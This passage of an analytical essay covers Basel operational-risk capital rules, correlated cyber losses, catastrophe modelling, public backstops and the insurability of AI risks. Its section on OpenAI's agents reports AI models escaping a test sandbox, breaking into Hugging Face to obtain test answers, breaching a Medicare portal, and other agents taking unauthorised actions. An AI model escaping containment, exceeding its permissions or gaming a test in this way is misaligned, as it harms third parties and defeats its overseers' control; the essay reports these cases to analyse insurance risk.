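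The results were therefore hard to compare. In the 2008 exercise, the typical AMA bank held capital equal to 10.8% of gross income, against 12.8% at other banks, although AMA banks had more frequent large losses for their size. In the US, by contrast, the models had a reputation for producing higher capital requirements. Ames and colleagues found that operational risk made up a median of 24% of risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, at eight large US banks in 2014. The average was 13% at 16 banks in Europe, Australia and Canada in 2012. Ames and colleagues thought higher estimates from US-approved models were a more likely explanation than US banks being twice as risky.

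The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed abolishing the AMA. The stated reasons were its complexity and the lack of comparability between banks' models, which had made capital figures more variable and eroded confidence in them. The Committee's *Basel III* (2017) finalised the decision, as part of a wider effort to reduce excessive variability in banks' measures of risk.

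These reasons don't include evidence that the models were wrong, which would have been hard to get. Over ten years, 42 banks with perfect models would be expected to have a total of 0.4 losses above the 1-in-1,000-year level that their capital was meant to cover, compared with about four breaches if their capital really covered only the 1-in-100-year loss. The whole industry would therefore have needed a decade to notice even a tenfold error in the probability, and longer if one crisis caused several of the breaches.

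### The formula that replaced them

The replacement starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size taken from its interest, fees and trading results. Capital is 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For larger banks, a multiplier then adjusts the result for past losses:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L / B)^0.8)

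B is the capital from the size calculation, and L is 15 times the bank's average annual losses over the past ten years. The multiplier is 1 when B and L are equal.

A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a B of €1.47 billion. If its losses average €98 million a year, L equals B and the capital stays at €1.47 billion. One additional €100 million loss in the decade raises the capital by about 3%, and doubling the average loss raises it by 24%. The formula is much steadier than a fitted tail because it doesn't estimate one. The loss history enters only as an average, in effect a historical ALE, and regulators chose the factor of 15. They may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank in their country, in which case past losses don't affect capital.

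### The case for keeping the models

Several critics of the old standard also disliked its replacement. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), Mignola, Cope and a colleague tested the proposed formula on hypothetical and realistic banks. They found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risk, and that its results generally varied more across banks than those from fitted loss models. They also complained that managers could do little to affect the capital figure. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) also criticises the formula as unstable and insensitive to risk, and proposes standardising the internal models instead. Both papers concern the 2016 proposal, which the Basel Committee revised before adopting it.

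These criticisms are partly fair, because a formula based on a bank's size and average past losses doesn't reflect recent improvements in its controls. But standardising the models would mainly have made banks' estimates more alike, without supplying the centuries of data the models needed.

The better argument for modelling is that banks learned from doing it. Ames and colleagues write that recording even modest losses makes staff more aware of operational risk, and that experts discussing a scenario often find new ways to control the risk. *Adios AMA* reports that, before the proposal, banks warned that abolishing the AMA would discourage investment in such work. Some of this work has survived. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* describes banks reusing their models to work out the extra capital that supervisors can require of individual banks, and ORX's *Risk measurement modelling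 beyond AMA* (2024) found that many banks were adapting theirs for day-to-day management.

### Lessons for cyber risk and AI

Banks could not reliably estimate the 1-in-1,000-year loss, even though they shared a definition of a loss, had to record every loss above a low threshold, and answered to supervisors who could reject their models. No cyber analyst has these advantages, and the public cyber databases give a known cost for only a few thousand incidents. A 1-in-200-year figure from a cyber simulation therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as the banks' estimates, and a figure for the theft of a frontier model's weights deserves more.

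One proposal from Ames and colleagues is to estimate a lower percentile, such as the 95th, and have regulators choose a multiplier to reach the desired level of safety. This would transfer well. The multiplier would still be a judgement, but people could see it and argue about it, which is harder when the same judgement is buried in software as the choice of a severity curve. A company with reasonable data on its ordinary cyber losses could use this method now. It would help less with catastrophic AI incidents, for which even the 95th percentile is a guess.

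Pooling loss data would also help, but ORX's way of protecting its members would not suit frontier AI. So few companies build frontier models that removing a company's name does little to hide its identity, and removing the account of what went wrong destroys the most useful part of the record. A simple formula based on revenue would be equally hard to copy, because bank regulators could check their percentages against years of recorded losses, and AI regulators have no such records.

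Ames and colleagues argue that a bank's capital for operational risk is effectively sized for its single worst event, because a huge fraud and the destruction of a building have little reason to happen together. Cyber losses often happen together because thousands of firms run the same software, which makes them harder to model in this respect.

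## One failure that hits many organisations

If an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to a cyber incident, each firm's ALE is $100,000 and the insurer expects ten losses a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the annual total is usually close to that, and the 1-in-200-year total is about $190 million.

Now suppose that all the firms run the same software. In any year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it brings down half of them at once, so each firm has a 0.5% chance of a loss from the shared flaw. The other 0.5% comes from problems specific to the firm. Each firm's ALE is still $100,000 and the expected total is still $100 million, but in one year in a hundred, about 500 firms have losses at once.

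| Insurer's annual loss | Independent | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $100 million | $100 million |
| Median year | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1-in-50 year | $170 million | $110 million |
| 1-in-200 year | $190 million | about $5 billion |

In most years, the portfolio with the shared flaw looks safer. An insurer with ten years of records has a 90% chance of never having seen the shared event. If it hasn't, it would probably estimate the expected loss at about $50 million, half the true figure. The firms can't see the problem either, because each one's chance of a loss is the same in both columns. Even a careful simulation of a single firm's losses leaves out the risk the firms share.

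Adding customers doesn't help much when they share a flaw. With 10,000 firms, the 1-in-200 total loss would stay at about 50 times the expected loss, whereas it would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times if the firms were independent. Pooling can also fail when single-firm losses have infinite means, but that cause doesn't apply here because no firm can lose more than $10 million.

### Correlation inside a firm and between firms

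Böhme and Kataria's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006) distinguishes correlated failures among computers inside one firm from correlated failures across the firms in an insurer's portfolio. Their companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), explains that correlation inside a firm affects whether it wants insurance, while correlation between firms affects what the insurer charges.

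Suppose a firm has 100 computers, each with a 1% chance a year of failing and costing it $100,000. If the computers fail independently, the firm will lose $300,000 or less in 98% of years and can pay that from its budget. If they all fail together, it has a 1% chance in any year of losing $10 million. The ALE is $100,000 either way, but the firm has little reason to buy insurance unless the computers fail together.

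The insurer has to hold capital for bad years. Suppose it holds enough to pay the total claims in a 1-in-200 year, and investors want a 10% annual return on the part above the expected loss. With a thousand independent firms, this adds about $9,000 to each premium. With the shared flaw, it adds about $490,000. A firm with an expected loss of $100,000 would then pay nearly $600,000, and many firms would go without insurance.

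Insurance therefore suits risks that are highly correlated within a firm but not between firms. Böhme and Kataria's example is an insider attack, in which an angry administrator can wreck every machine at one employer but has no access to other firms' machines. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, cause losses that are highly correlated both within and between firms, so firms want cover that is expensive to provide.

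Böhme and Kataria also estimated correlation between firms using honeynets, networks of decoy computers that record attacks. They call the results rough. Decoys measure how often attackers try, and attempts can rise at many firms at once without causing widespread losses.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes two ways losses can become linked. Firms may share a weakness, such as the same server software, or a problem may spread from one firm to the next. The number of users limits the damage from a shared weakness, while the damage from a spreading problem also depends on how quickly people cut the connections.

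### What shared failures have cost

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 involved both a shared weakness and contagion. Russian military intelligence broke into a Ukrainian company that made tax software and used the software to deliver malware, which spread by itself through networks around the world. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) puts the damage at about $10 billion.

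In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The fault could not spread to machines without CrowdStrike's software.

Nobody added up the victims' accounts for either event. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 published estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, and chose one figure for each catastrophe.

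| Event | Published estimates | Figure chosen | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $3 billion to $57 billion | $10 billion | White House estimate |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | $4 billion | $4 billion | The only figure available |
| MOVEit file-transfer attacks, 2023 | $1 billion to $15.8 billion | $1 billion | Review of the underlying records |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1 billion to $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion | Better fit with insured losses |

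Both ends of the NotPetya range come from one RAND study. Without them, the estimates run only from $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion figure comes from an off-the-cuff remark Johansmeyer made at a conference. The modelling firm Cyence estimated losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $1.7 billion and its competitor Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion, although Parametrix's study covered the Fortune 500, the largest US companies.

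Forecasts of large losses depend on the costs assumed for past events. Henderson and colleagues estimated that a $200 billion event would happen about once in 206 years, assuming that MOVEit cost $2 billion. On their power law, the estimate would be about once in 340 years if MOVEit cost $1 billion, and about once in 45 years if it cost $15.8 billion.

The 24 events cost about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, or roughly $13 billion a year. But viruses and worms released before 2005 caused 82% of the total, and the average from 2009 onwards is about $1.4 billion a year. Johansmeyer concludes that catastrophes have become rarer and milder, and that society can absorb them.

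The early figures are the weakest part of this argument. For eight events, the only source is mi2g, a security firm that other experts accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer describes the figure for a 1998 virus as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". If the early losses are exaggerated, so is the decline. The record also can't rule out a much worse event, since an event with a 1% annual probability has a 76% chance of not happening in 27 years.

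Failures that hit many firms cost more than separate incidents at the same number of firms would. In a 2021 study of 50 incidents that spread beyond the first victim, the Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $90 million and a median of 31 further organisations affected. A typical single-firm incident cost about $200,000, so 31 of them would cost about $6 million. Lists of notable incidents probably over-represent expensive ones, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold gap.

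### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, reports that Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the release. The day after the release, Baptista, Sterling and Katsumura (2026), in *Millions of Hacking Attempts as Companies, Governments Rush to Patch PHP Flaws*, described the rush to install the fixes.

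*Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reported that a shared cyber event could bring billions of dollars in claims, more than current risk models allow for. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers. In early November, Hinton found that insurers had still not received large numbers of claims.

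Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the insurer Coalition, called this gap normal and temporary. Coalition sells cyber insurance and a risk-management service, so it has an interest in keeping customers worried. But he is right about delays. In the Advisen data, the first notice of an incident came about six months after it on average. Two quiet weeks are therefore weak evidence of a small loss, and any total published in early November would have been a forecast.

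Some organisations suffered losses without a break-in. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. An insurer that had assumed a loss at every site running PHP would have been badly wrong, because the damage depended on whether owners could install the fix before attackers reached their sites.

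### How a cyber catastrophe model works

Insurers have long used catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes. A cyber version replaces the map of coastlines and fault lines with a map of who depends on which technology. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, recommend a similar separation between how a risk arrives and what it hits. The calculation has five steps:

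1. List the cloud provider, operating system, email service and other shared technology that each policyholder depends on.
2. Write a set of possible events, such as a three-day cloud outage or a new worm, and give each an annual probability.
3. Work out each event's footprint, meaning which policyholders it hits, how badly and for how long.
4. Apply the policy terms to each policyholder's loss.
5. Add up the payments, and repeat for thousands of simulated years.

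Policy terms can greatly reduce how much of a loss the insurer covers. Suppose a cloud outage costs a firm $1 million a day for three days. A 12-hour waiting period and a $500,000 deductible would reduce the insured loss from $3 million to $2 million. If the policy also has a $1 million limit on losses caused by a supplier, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm bears the other $2 million.

Insurers call the ALE the average annual loss, and they describe a 1-in-200 loss as having a 200-year return period.

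The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office built artificial portfolios from insurers' data for its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). It ran three attacks through a commercial model, using 10,000 simulations.

| Simulated attack | Insurers covered | Average annual loss | 1-in-50 | 1-in-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email provider | 23 small | $20.5 million | not given | over $1.7 billion |
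| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | 13 larger | $118 million | $1.6 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware worm in an operating system | 61 of all sizes | $239 million | $0 | $49.2 billion |

The portfolios differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. In the worm scenario, the average annual loss is about 6% of the $4.17 billion that the 61 insurers collect in cyber premiums. But the entire average comes from the worst 2% of years, and the 1-in-1,000 loss equals almost 12 years of premiums.

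The worm loss rises from $3.3 billion at the 1-in-100 level to $49.2 billion at the 1-in-1,000 level. A Pareto tail with an α of about 0.85 would rise at the same rate, and its average would be infinite. Policy limits keep the insurers' average loss finite, but the extreme estimates are still imprecise. Only ten of the 10,000 simulated years are worse than the 1-in-1,000 loss, so sampling error alone would typically move that estimate by more than a third. The Federal Insurance Office ignored exclusions and reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy), so the insurers' actual losses would be smaller.

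The probabilities and the footprints require the most judgement. If the shared flaw in the thousand-firm example hit 5% of the firms instead of half, a year with the event would cost about $550 million rather than $5 billion. Past events are a poor guide to the probabilities because attackers adapt. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, considers game theory as an alternative because it accounts for how attackers choose their targets. But the modeller would then have to know what attackers want and how well they choose, which CISA thinks is at least as hard.

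### From $2.8 billion to $1 trillion

GAO reported that a severe cyber event could cost the United States between $2.8 billion and $1 trillion. It took the range from a CISA study first issued in 2020, which had taken it from scenarios published by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The lower figure is for an outage of a day or less at a large cloud provider, and the upper one is for the worst version of an attack that damages 50 power generators and blacks out the north-eastern United States. *Backstopping Losses* (Banham, 2023) called the range astounding, but it is less so given that the two figures describe such different events.

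| Source | Event | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2018 | US cloud outage, from half a day to 11 days | $2.8 billion to $23.8 billion | – |
| Lloyd's, 2017 | Mass attack on one software vulnerability, worldwide | $9.7 billion to $28.7 billion | – |
| Lloyd's, 2019 | Worldwide malware infection | $85 billion to $193 billion | – |
| Lloyd's, 2015 | US blackout | $243 billion to $1.02 trillion | – |
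| Federal Insurance Office | Ransomware worm, US insurers | $49.2 billion insured | 1 in 1,000 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Any event affecting many firms | $200 billion | about 1 in 206 |

CISA notes that the Lloyd's scenarios illustrate how large a loss could be, not how likely it is. An ALE also requires a probability. A trillion-dollar blackout would add $10 billion a year to expected losses if its annual probability were 1%, but $100 million if it were 0.01%. CISA warns against using the scenarios on their own for cost-benefit analysis.

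The estimates that come with probabilities seem far apart. Interpolating on the Federal Insurance Office's curve gives a loss from a worm of roughly $8 billion at a probability of 1 in 206, compared with $200 billion from Henderson and colleagues. Much of this gap may be due to scope, because the office counted only insured losses. In the Lloyd's scenarios that CISA examined, insurance covered between 7% and 17% of the cost. If it covered a tenth here, the $8 billion would correspond to about $80 billion in total, and the two estimates would differ by a factor of less than three. Cyence's and Parametrix's estimates for the CrowdStrike outage differed by a similar factor, even though that event had already happened.

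The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* says that most scenarios for extreme cyber events are hard to compare because they differ in method, assumptions and scope. It proposes a common model that starts with the industries hit first and then follows the damage to the industries that depend on them. This would make scenarios easier to compare, but would not show how likely they are.

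### Whether private insurers can carry it

In September 2026 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics said that extreme cyber accumulation, like pandemics, "by definition" exceeds what the private sector can bear. They pointed out that three companies controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024 and that three process 97% of credit card transactions. They recommended combining public money, reinsurance and capital-market instruments (study described in Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*).

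The claim that private insurers cannot pay for extreme losses is true by definition, because a loss they could pay would not count as extreme. It does not establish how large a loss must be before they cannot pay.

Recent prices suggest that insurers have enough capital to take on more cyber risk. US cyber premiums fell by 7.1% in 2024, to $9.1 billion, mainly because insurers cut prices. Premiums grew by nearly 11% in 2025 as firms bought more policies, although prices were still soft. Insurers short of capital would be more likely to raise prices, as they did in 2021.

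Investors have also begun to take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They earn interest on these bonds but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The insurer Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond, worth $45 million, in January 2023, and later ones have been larger. A $45 million bond would pay less than a thousandth of the worm loss at 1 in 1,000.

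That $49.2 billion would ruin an insurer that sold only cyber policies. It is less than 5% of the $1.06 trillion that US property and casualty insurers collected in premiums in 2024, so the wider industry could probably pay it, but might not be able to cover a trillion-dollar blackout.

Insurers have also avoided much of the extreme risk by not covering it. GAO describes exclusions for war and for failures of power and telecommunications networks, and reports that some insurers halved their cyber limits in 2021, from $10 million to about $5 million. WannaCry caused about $4 billion of economic losses, of which insurers bore about $60 million. Falling prices for policies with these exclusions show only that the market can carry the risks it has agreed to cover.

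### Public backstops

The US government already shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Once the industry's losses pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of what an insurer loses above a deductible, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year for government and insurers. The deductible is 20% of the insurer's annual premiums across all eligible kinds of insurance, so a large insurer could lose $1 billion to a cyberattack and receive nothing from the government.

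The programme can cover cyberattacks, but only if the Treasury certifies them as terrorism. To qualify, an attack must be violent or dangerous, aim to coerce the public or the government, and cause damage in the United States or a few other specified places. CrowdStrike's faulty update could not have qualified because it was an accident, and attacks by criminals who used the PHP flaws for money would be unlikely to qualify. As of 2022, the Treasury had not certified any attack.

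GAO recommended in 2022 that the Treasury and CISA assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks justify a separate federal response. In March 2024 the Treasury decided to explore what form that response might take. As of April 2026 the Treasury had not told GAO when it would finish.

The best argument for a government backstop is that it can spread the losses from one terrible year over many ordinary ones. Robert Hartwig, an insurance economist whom Banham interviewed, says a government can do this because it can borrow far more than private insurers. In the thousand-firm example, the expected loss of $100 million a year is affordable, but finding $5 billion all at once is difficult.

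Opponents of a government backstop for cyber insurance think it is too early for one. State insurance regulators told the Federal Insurance Office that cyber cover had not become scarce the way terrorism cover did after the September 2001 attacks. Johansmeyer says government schemes may be hasty, given past losses. A backstop could also encourage firms to take more risk, so GAO wants any scheme to include security requirements and make insurers and policyholders contribute.

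Past losses are a weak argument against preparing for a rare event, but ordinary cover is not in short supply, which is a good reason not to subsidise it. A scheme limited to losses far larger than private insurers can cover would largely address both concerns. Doing nothing also leaves taxpayers exposed. GAO points out that the United States had no programme for business income lost in a pandemic before 2020, and then spent trillions of dollars responding to one.

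### When the shared dependency is an AI model

A foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many companies build into their own products, could take the place of the shared software in the thousand-firm example. If the provider's servers fail, every product that relies on them stops, as in a cloud outage. If the provider releases a faulty update, all its customers can get the fault on the same day, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Speed adds to the danger. Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics warns, in Hinton's account, that when institutions act instantly on similar models, a shock can spread before anyone has time to respond.

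The PHP flaws gave attackers much the same power over any vulnerable server, but what a foundation model does depends on the instructions, data and permissions each customer gives it. The same bad output might embarrass a firm whose chatbot only answers questions, but cost millions at a firm that lets the model make payments. A modeller therefore can't estimate the footprint from a customer list alone.

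Repairs differ too. Each website's owner or host had to install the PHP fix, whereas an AI company can change a model on its own servers for everyone at once. It can't do this for copies of weights it has published. It may also have no complete fix, because retraining can make a bad behaviour rarer without removing it.

Switching suppliers may offer less protection with AI models than with ordinary software. Operating systems written separately seldom have the same bug, but competing AI models are trained on much of the same text by similar methods, so they may share weaknesses. If they do, an insurer that counted each provider as a separate risk would underestimate its losses in its worst year.

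AI can also contribute to simultaneous losses at firms that don't use it. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that the researchers who disclosed the PHP flaws found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. In Actuarial Post's *PHP2Shell*, the ratings company Moody's comments on the concern that AI will speed up both the discovery of such flaws and their use in attacks. The firms at risk in October all used PHP, and a list of the AI products they bought would not have identified them.

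## AI incidents, claims and the behaviour of insurers

An insurer pricing the failure of a widely used AI model would normally start from past losses, but it has very few for AI. Sasha Romanosky, whose 2016 study is still the usual benchmark for the cost of a data breach, and Celine Robinson looked for such losses in insurers' filings with state regulators, federal lawsuit records and a public database of AI incidents for RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). Hinton (2026) reports their main findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

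### Counts without rates or costs

The incident database held 713 public incidents involving generative AI, of which 599 (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. In a separate database of 249 generative AI lawsuits, most cases (150, or 60%) instead concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

The lists of incidents and lawsuits mostly describe different events, so an analyst can't multiply the rate of incidents by the average cost of a lawsuit. The lists also don't help an ordinary business much because, as Insurance Business' *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (2026) points out, firms that use AI in their work barely appear in the data. A bank estimating what its customer-service chatbot might cost it would have at most 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits to look through.

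Calculating a frequency also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of companies using AI and for how long. Without one, 713 incidents could mean a high failure rate or a low one. The counts are also incomplete, since RAND warns that confirmation of incidents is patchy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 453 AI incidents in 2025, while Stanford's AI Index counted 362. Wolfe Research estimated that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against US businesses in 2025 alone, more than three times the total in the database RAND used.

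Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to supply the missing exposure measure. Their report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, and Romanosky is among its many authors. They combined several public counts into an index of incidents and several measures of activity into an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years.

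Trout and colleagues say these data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. Even if the figures are right, they are only partly reassuring, because the annual loss depends on the number of incidents per year, which quadrupled.

Data on severity are even weaker. Few incidents have a dollar figure, and the known figures vary widely. CyberCube, which builds cyber catastrophe models for insurers, sorts AI losses into six "event families". *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) illustrates these families with real cases.

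| Event family | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Legal breaches in how a model was built | Anthropic's training on pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement |
| Wrong output that a person relies on | Deloitte Australia's report with invented citations | part of a fee of about A$440,000 |
| Wrong automated decision | Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund | C$812 |
| Physical harm | A death involving Tesla's Autopilot | $243 million jury award |
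| AI as a weapon | A deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup | about $25.6 million |
| Failure of a shared model or supplier | – | – |

The four exact amounts average about $440 million, or about $90 million without Anthropic's settlement. Neither average is useful as a severity estimate, because people remember these cases for being enormous or absurd. The last row has no amount, although it describes the failure that could hit thousands of firms on the same day.

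### AI losses under other labels

Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes of claims. Allianz says this is because staff file most AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' claims, and most insurers have no way to track them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

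Allianz distinguishes losses that an AI system causes directly from those in which AI plays some other part. For example, investors filed 22 lawsuits in the first eight months of 2026 accusing companies of exaggerating their use of AI, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Criminals also use AI to make ordinary fraud more convincing. And some firms depend on AI so heavily that an outage that AI did not cause costs them more. When one large retailer's supply-chain platform failed, its AI forecasting and warehouse tools failed too, and workers using paper picked the wrong products.

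AI did not cause the retailer's outage, so it is unclear how much of the loss should be attributed to AI. The same problem affects the FBI's figure of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025. Some of those victims would have fallen for an ordinary phishing email, and nobody has measured how much of the loss is uplift, the extra harm that AI made possible.

Allianz calls confirmed AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". It has set up a centre for AI risk and has a commercial reason to say so, but cyber records do already contain some AI losses. Anyone who calculates a separate ALE for AI and adds it to the one for cyber therefore risks counting those losses twice.

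### OpenAI's agents

The most alarming incidents of 2026 caused very little financial loss. On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the intruder was its own AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sealed environment with safeguards switched off, when the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that contained them. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they had inferred the test answers were stored. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

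By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

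The evaluation group METR documented 44 incidents, involving all the major companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

Unusually, the institute's figure is a rate: 8% per safety test, with a 95% range of about 4% to 15%. But testers design these tests to find problems. A company would still need to know how often its customers' use resembles the tests, and how often an unauthorised action causes any damage.

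CSIS judges that none of the summer's breakouts caused substantial harm. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, but that figure is a negotiating demand, not a measure of its loss. These cases are better evidence that a costly incident is possible than of how much one would cost. The three-month silence over the Medicare portal suggests that the list for 2026 is still incomplete.

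### What four years without a catastrophe can show

Frontier AI has caused no catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put it into general use, though this depends on the definition of catastrophe. Trout and colleagues note that insurers use the word for rare losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is large enough, but it resulted from how people at Anthropic obtained books, not from anything a model did. The FBI's $893 million is the sum of losses from many separate crimes.

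A stricter definition would count only single events in which a frontier model's actions or misuse caused more than $50 billion of damage. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for events above that size. No event has come close to it. Probably none has reached even $1 billion, but claims arrive late, and losses from the PHP flaws that researchers found with AI in October 2026 may still grow.

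Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year. The chance of none in four years is

P(no events in 4 years) = e^(−4λ)

The probability of having seen no catastrophe so far falls to 5% when the annual rate, λ, is about 0.75. At any higher rate, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe by now, so 0.75 a year is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same limit by dividing three by the number of years without an event. Much lower rates are also consistent with the record.

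| True rate | Chance of no catastrophe in four years | Expected annual loss at $100 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 a year | 5% | $75 billion |
| 1 in 10 years | 67% | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 years | 96% | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 99.6% | $100 million |

The absence of events so far is only 1.4 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 100 years as at 1 in 10, so it is weak evidence for choosing between expected annual losses of $1 billion and $10 billion. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 1 in 100 years would take 300 years without an event.

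The $100 billion in the table is the premise of a scenario in the AIUC report by Trout and colleagues, who assign it no probability. They write that a catastrophe with direct damage of about that size could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* presents the $100 billion as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe could cost. The AIUC report may also overstate the scale of losses, since it puts US losses from the CrowdStrike outage at some tens of billions of dollars. The highest figure in Johansmeyer's collection was $5.4 billion, though that covered only the largest companies.

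An analyst who must enter a single rate can combine the record of no events with a starting assumption, as banks did when they had no large losses of their own. If every rate seems equally plausible at the start, the average estimate after four years without an event is 0.25 a year. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to low rates, produces an estimate of 0.125. At $100 billion per event, the expected annual loss is $25 billion under the first assumption and $12.5 billion under the second, and no data support choosing one over the other.

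Counting companies separately doesn't add much information. If five developers each had four years without an incident, the 20 company-years give an upper limit of 0.15 incidents a year per company, but the limit for all five together is still 0.75 a year.

Even 0.75 may be too low for the models now in use. The calculation treats a year of 2023's chatbots as equal to a year of 2026's agents. If the risk doubled every year, most of the total risk so far fell in the latest year, and the limit on the current rate becomes

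3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 1.6 a year

If the risk grew 4.5-fold each year, as fast as the usage index did, the upper limit is 2.3 catastrophes a year. The limit would be higher if catastrophe became possible only recently. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If an analyst thought this ability was the real source of danger, the relevant record would be only eight months without a catastrophe, which gives an upper limit of 4.5 a year.

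The record can rule out 4.5 catastrophes a year, a rate nobody seriously expects, only if old models are assumed to be a fair guide to new ones. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase during a one-year insurance policy, so the early years may understate today's risk. The early years could also overstate it, if safeguards have improved faster than abilities. Analysts who want a narrower range have to rely on experts' judgement about how models lead to harm.

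### How insurers have reacted

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their behaviour might show what they privately think of it. RAND sorts them into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and a majority whose policies do neither. The same insurer can take different approaches in different kinds of policy.

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

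CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. This figure doesn't show how many policies exclude AI, because insurers may not use the exclusions they request. AIG, for instance, filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

Some insurers expressly cover AI risks, but only in small amounts. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The specialist Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

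According to AIUC, more than 90% of the exposure from AI agents was in silent policies, which neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, as of March 2026. A customer with such a policy might collect on a claim or might end up in court, depending on wording that predates the technology. The premium includes no separate charge for AI, so nobody can infer an expected AI loss from it.

Insurers may have adopted the exclusions even if they expect average losses from AI to be low. An insurer that expected $1 million a year in AI claims could charge for them, but it might prefer to exclude the risk if it could not rule out a year with $1 billion in claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford for one AI provider's mistake to turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. His concern is that losses would be correlated, which is possible even when the annual average is low.

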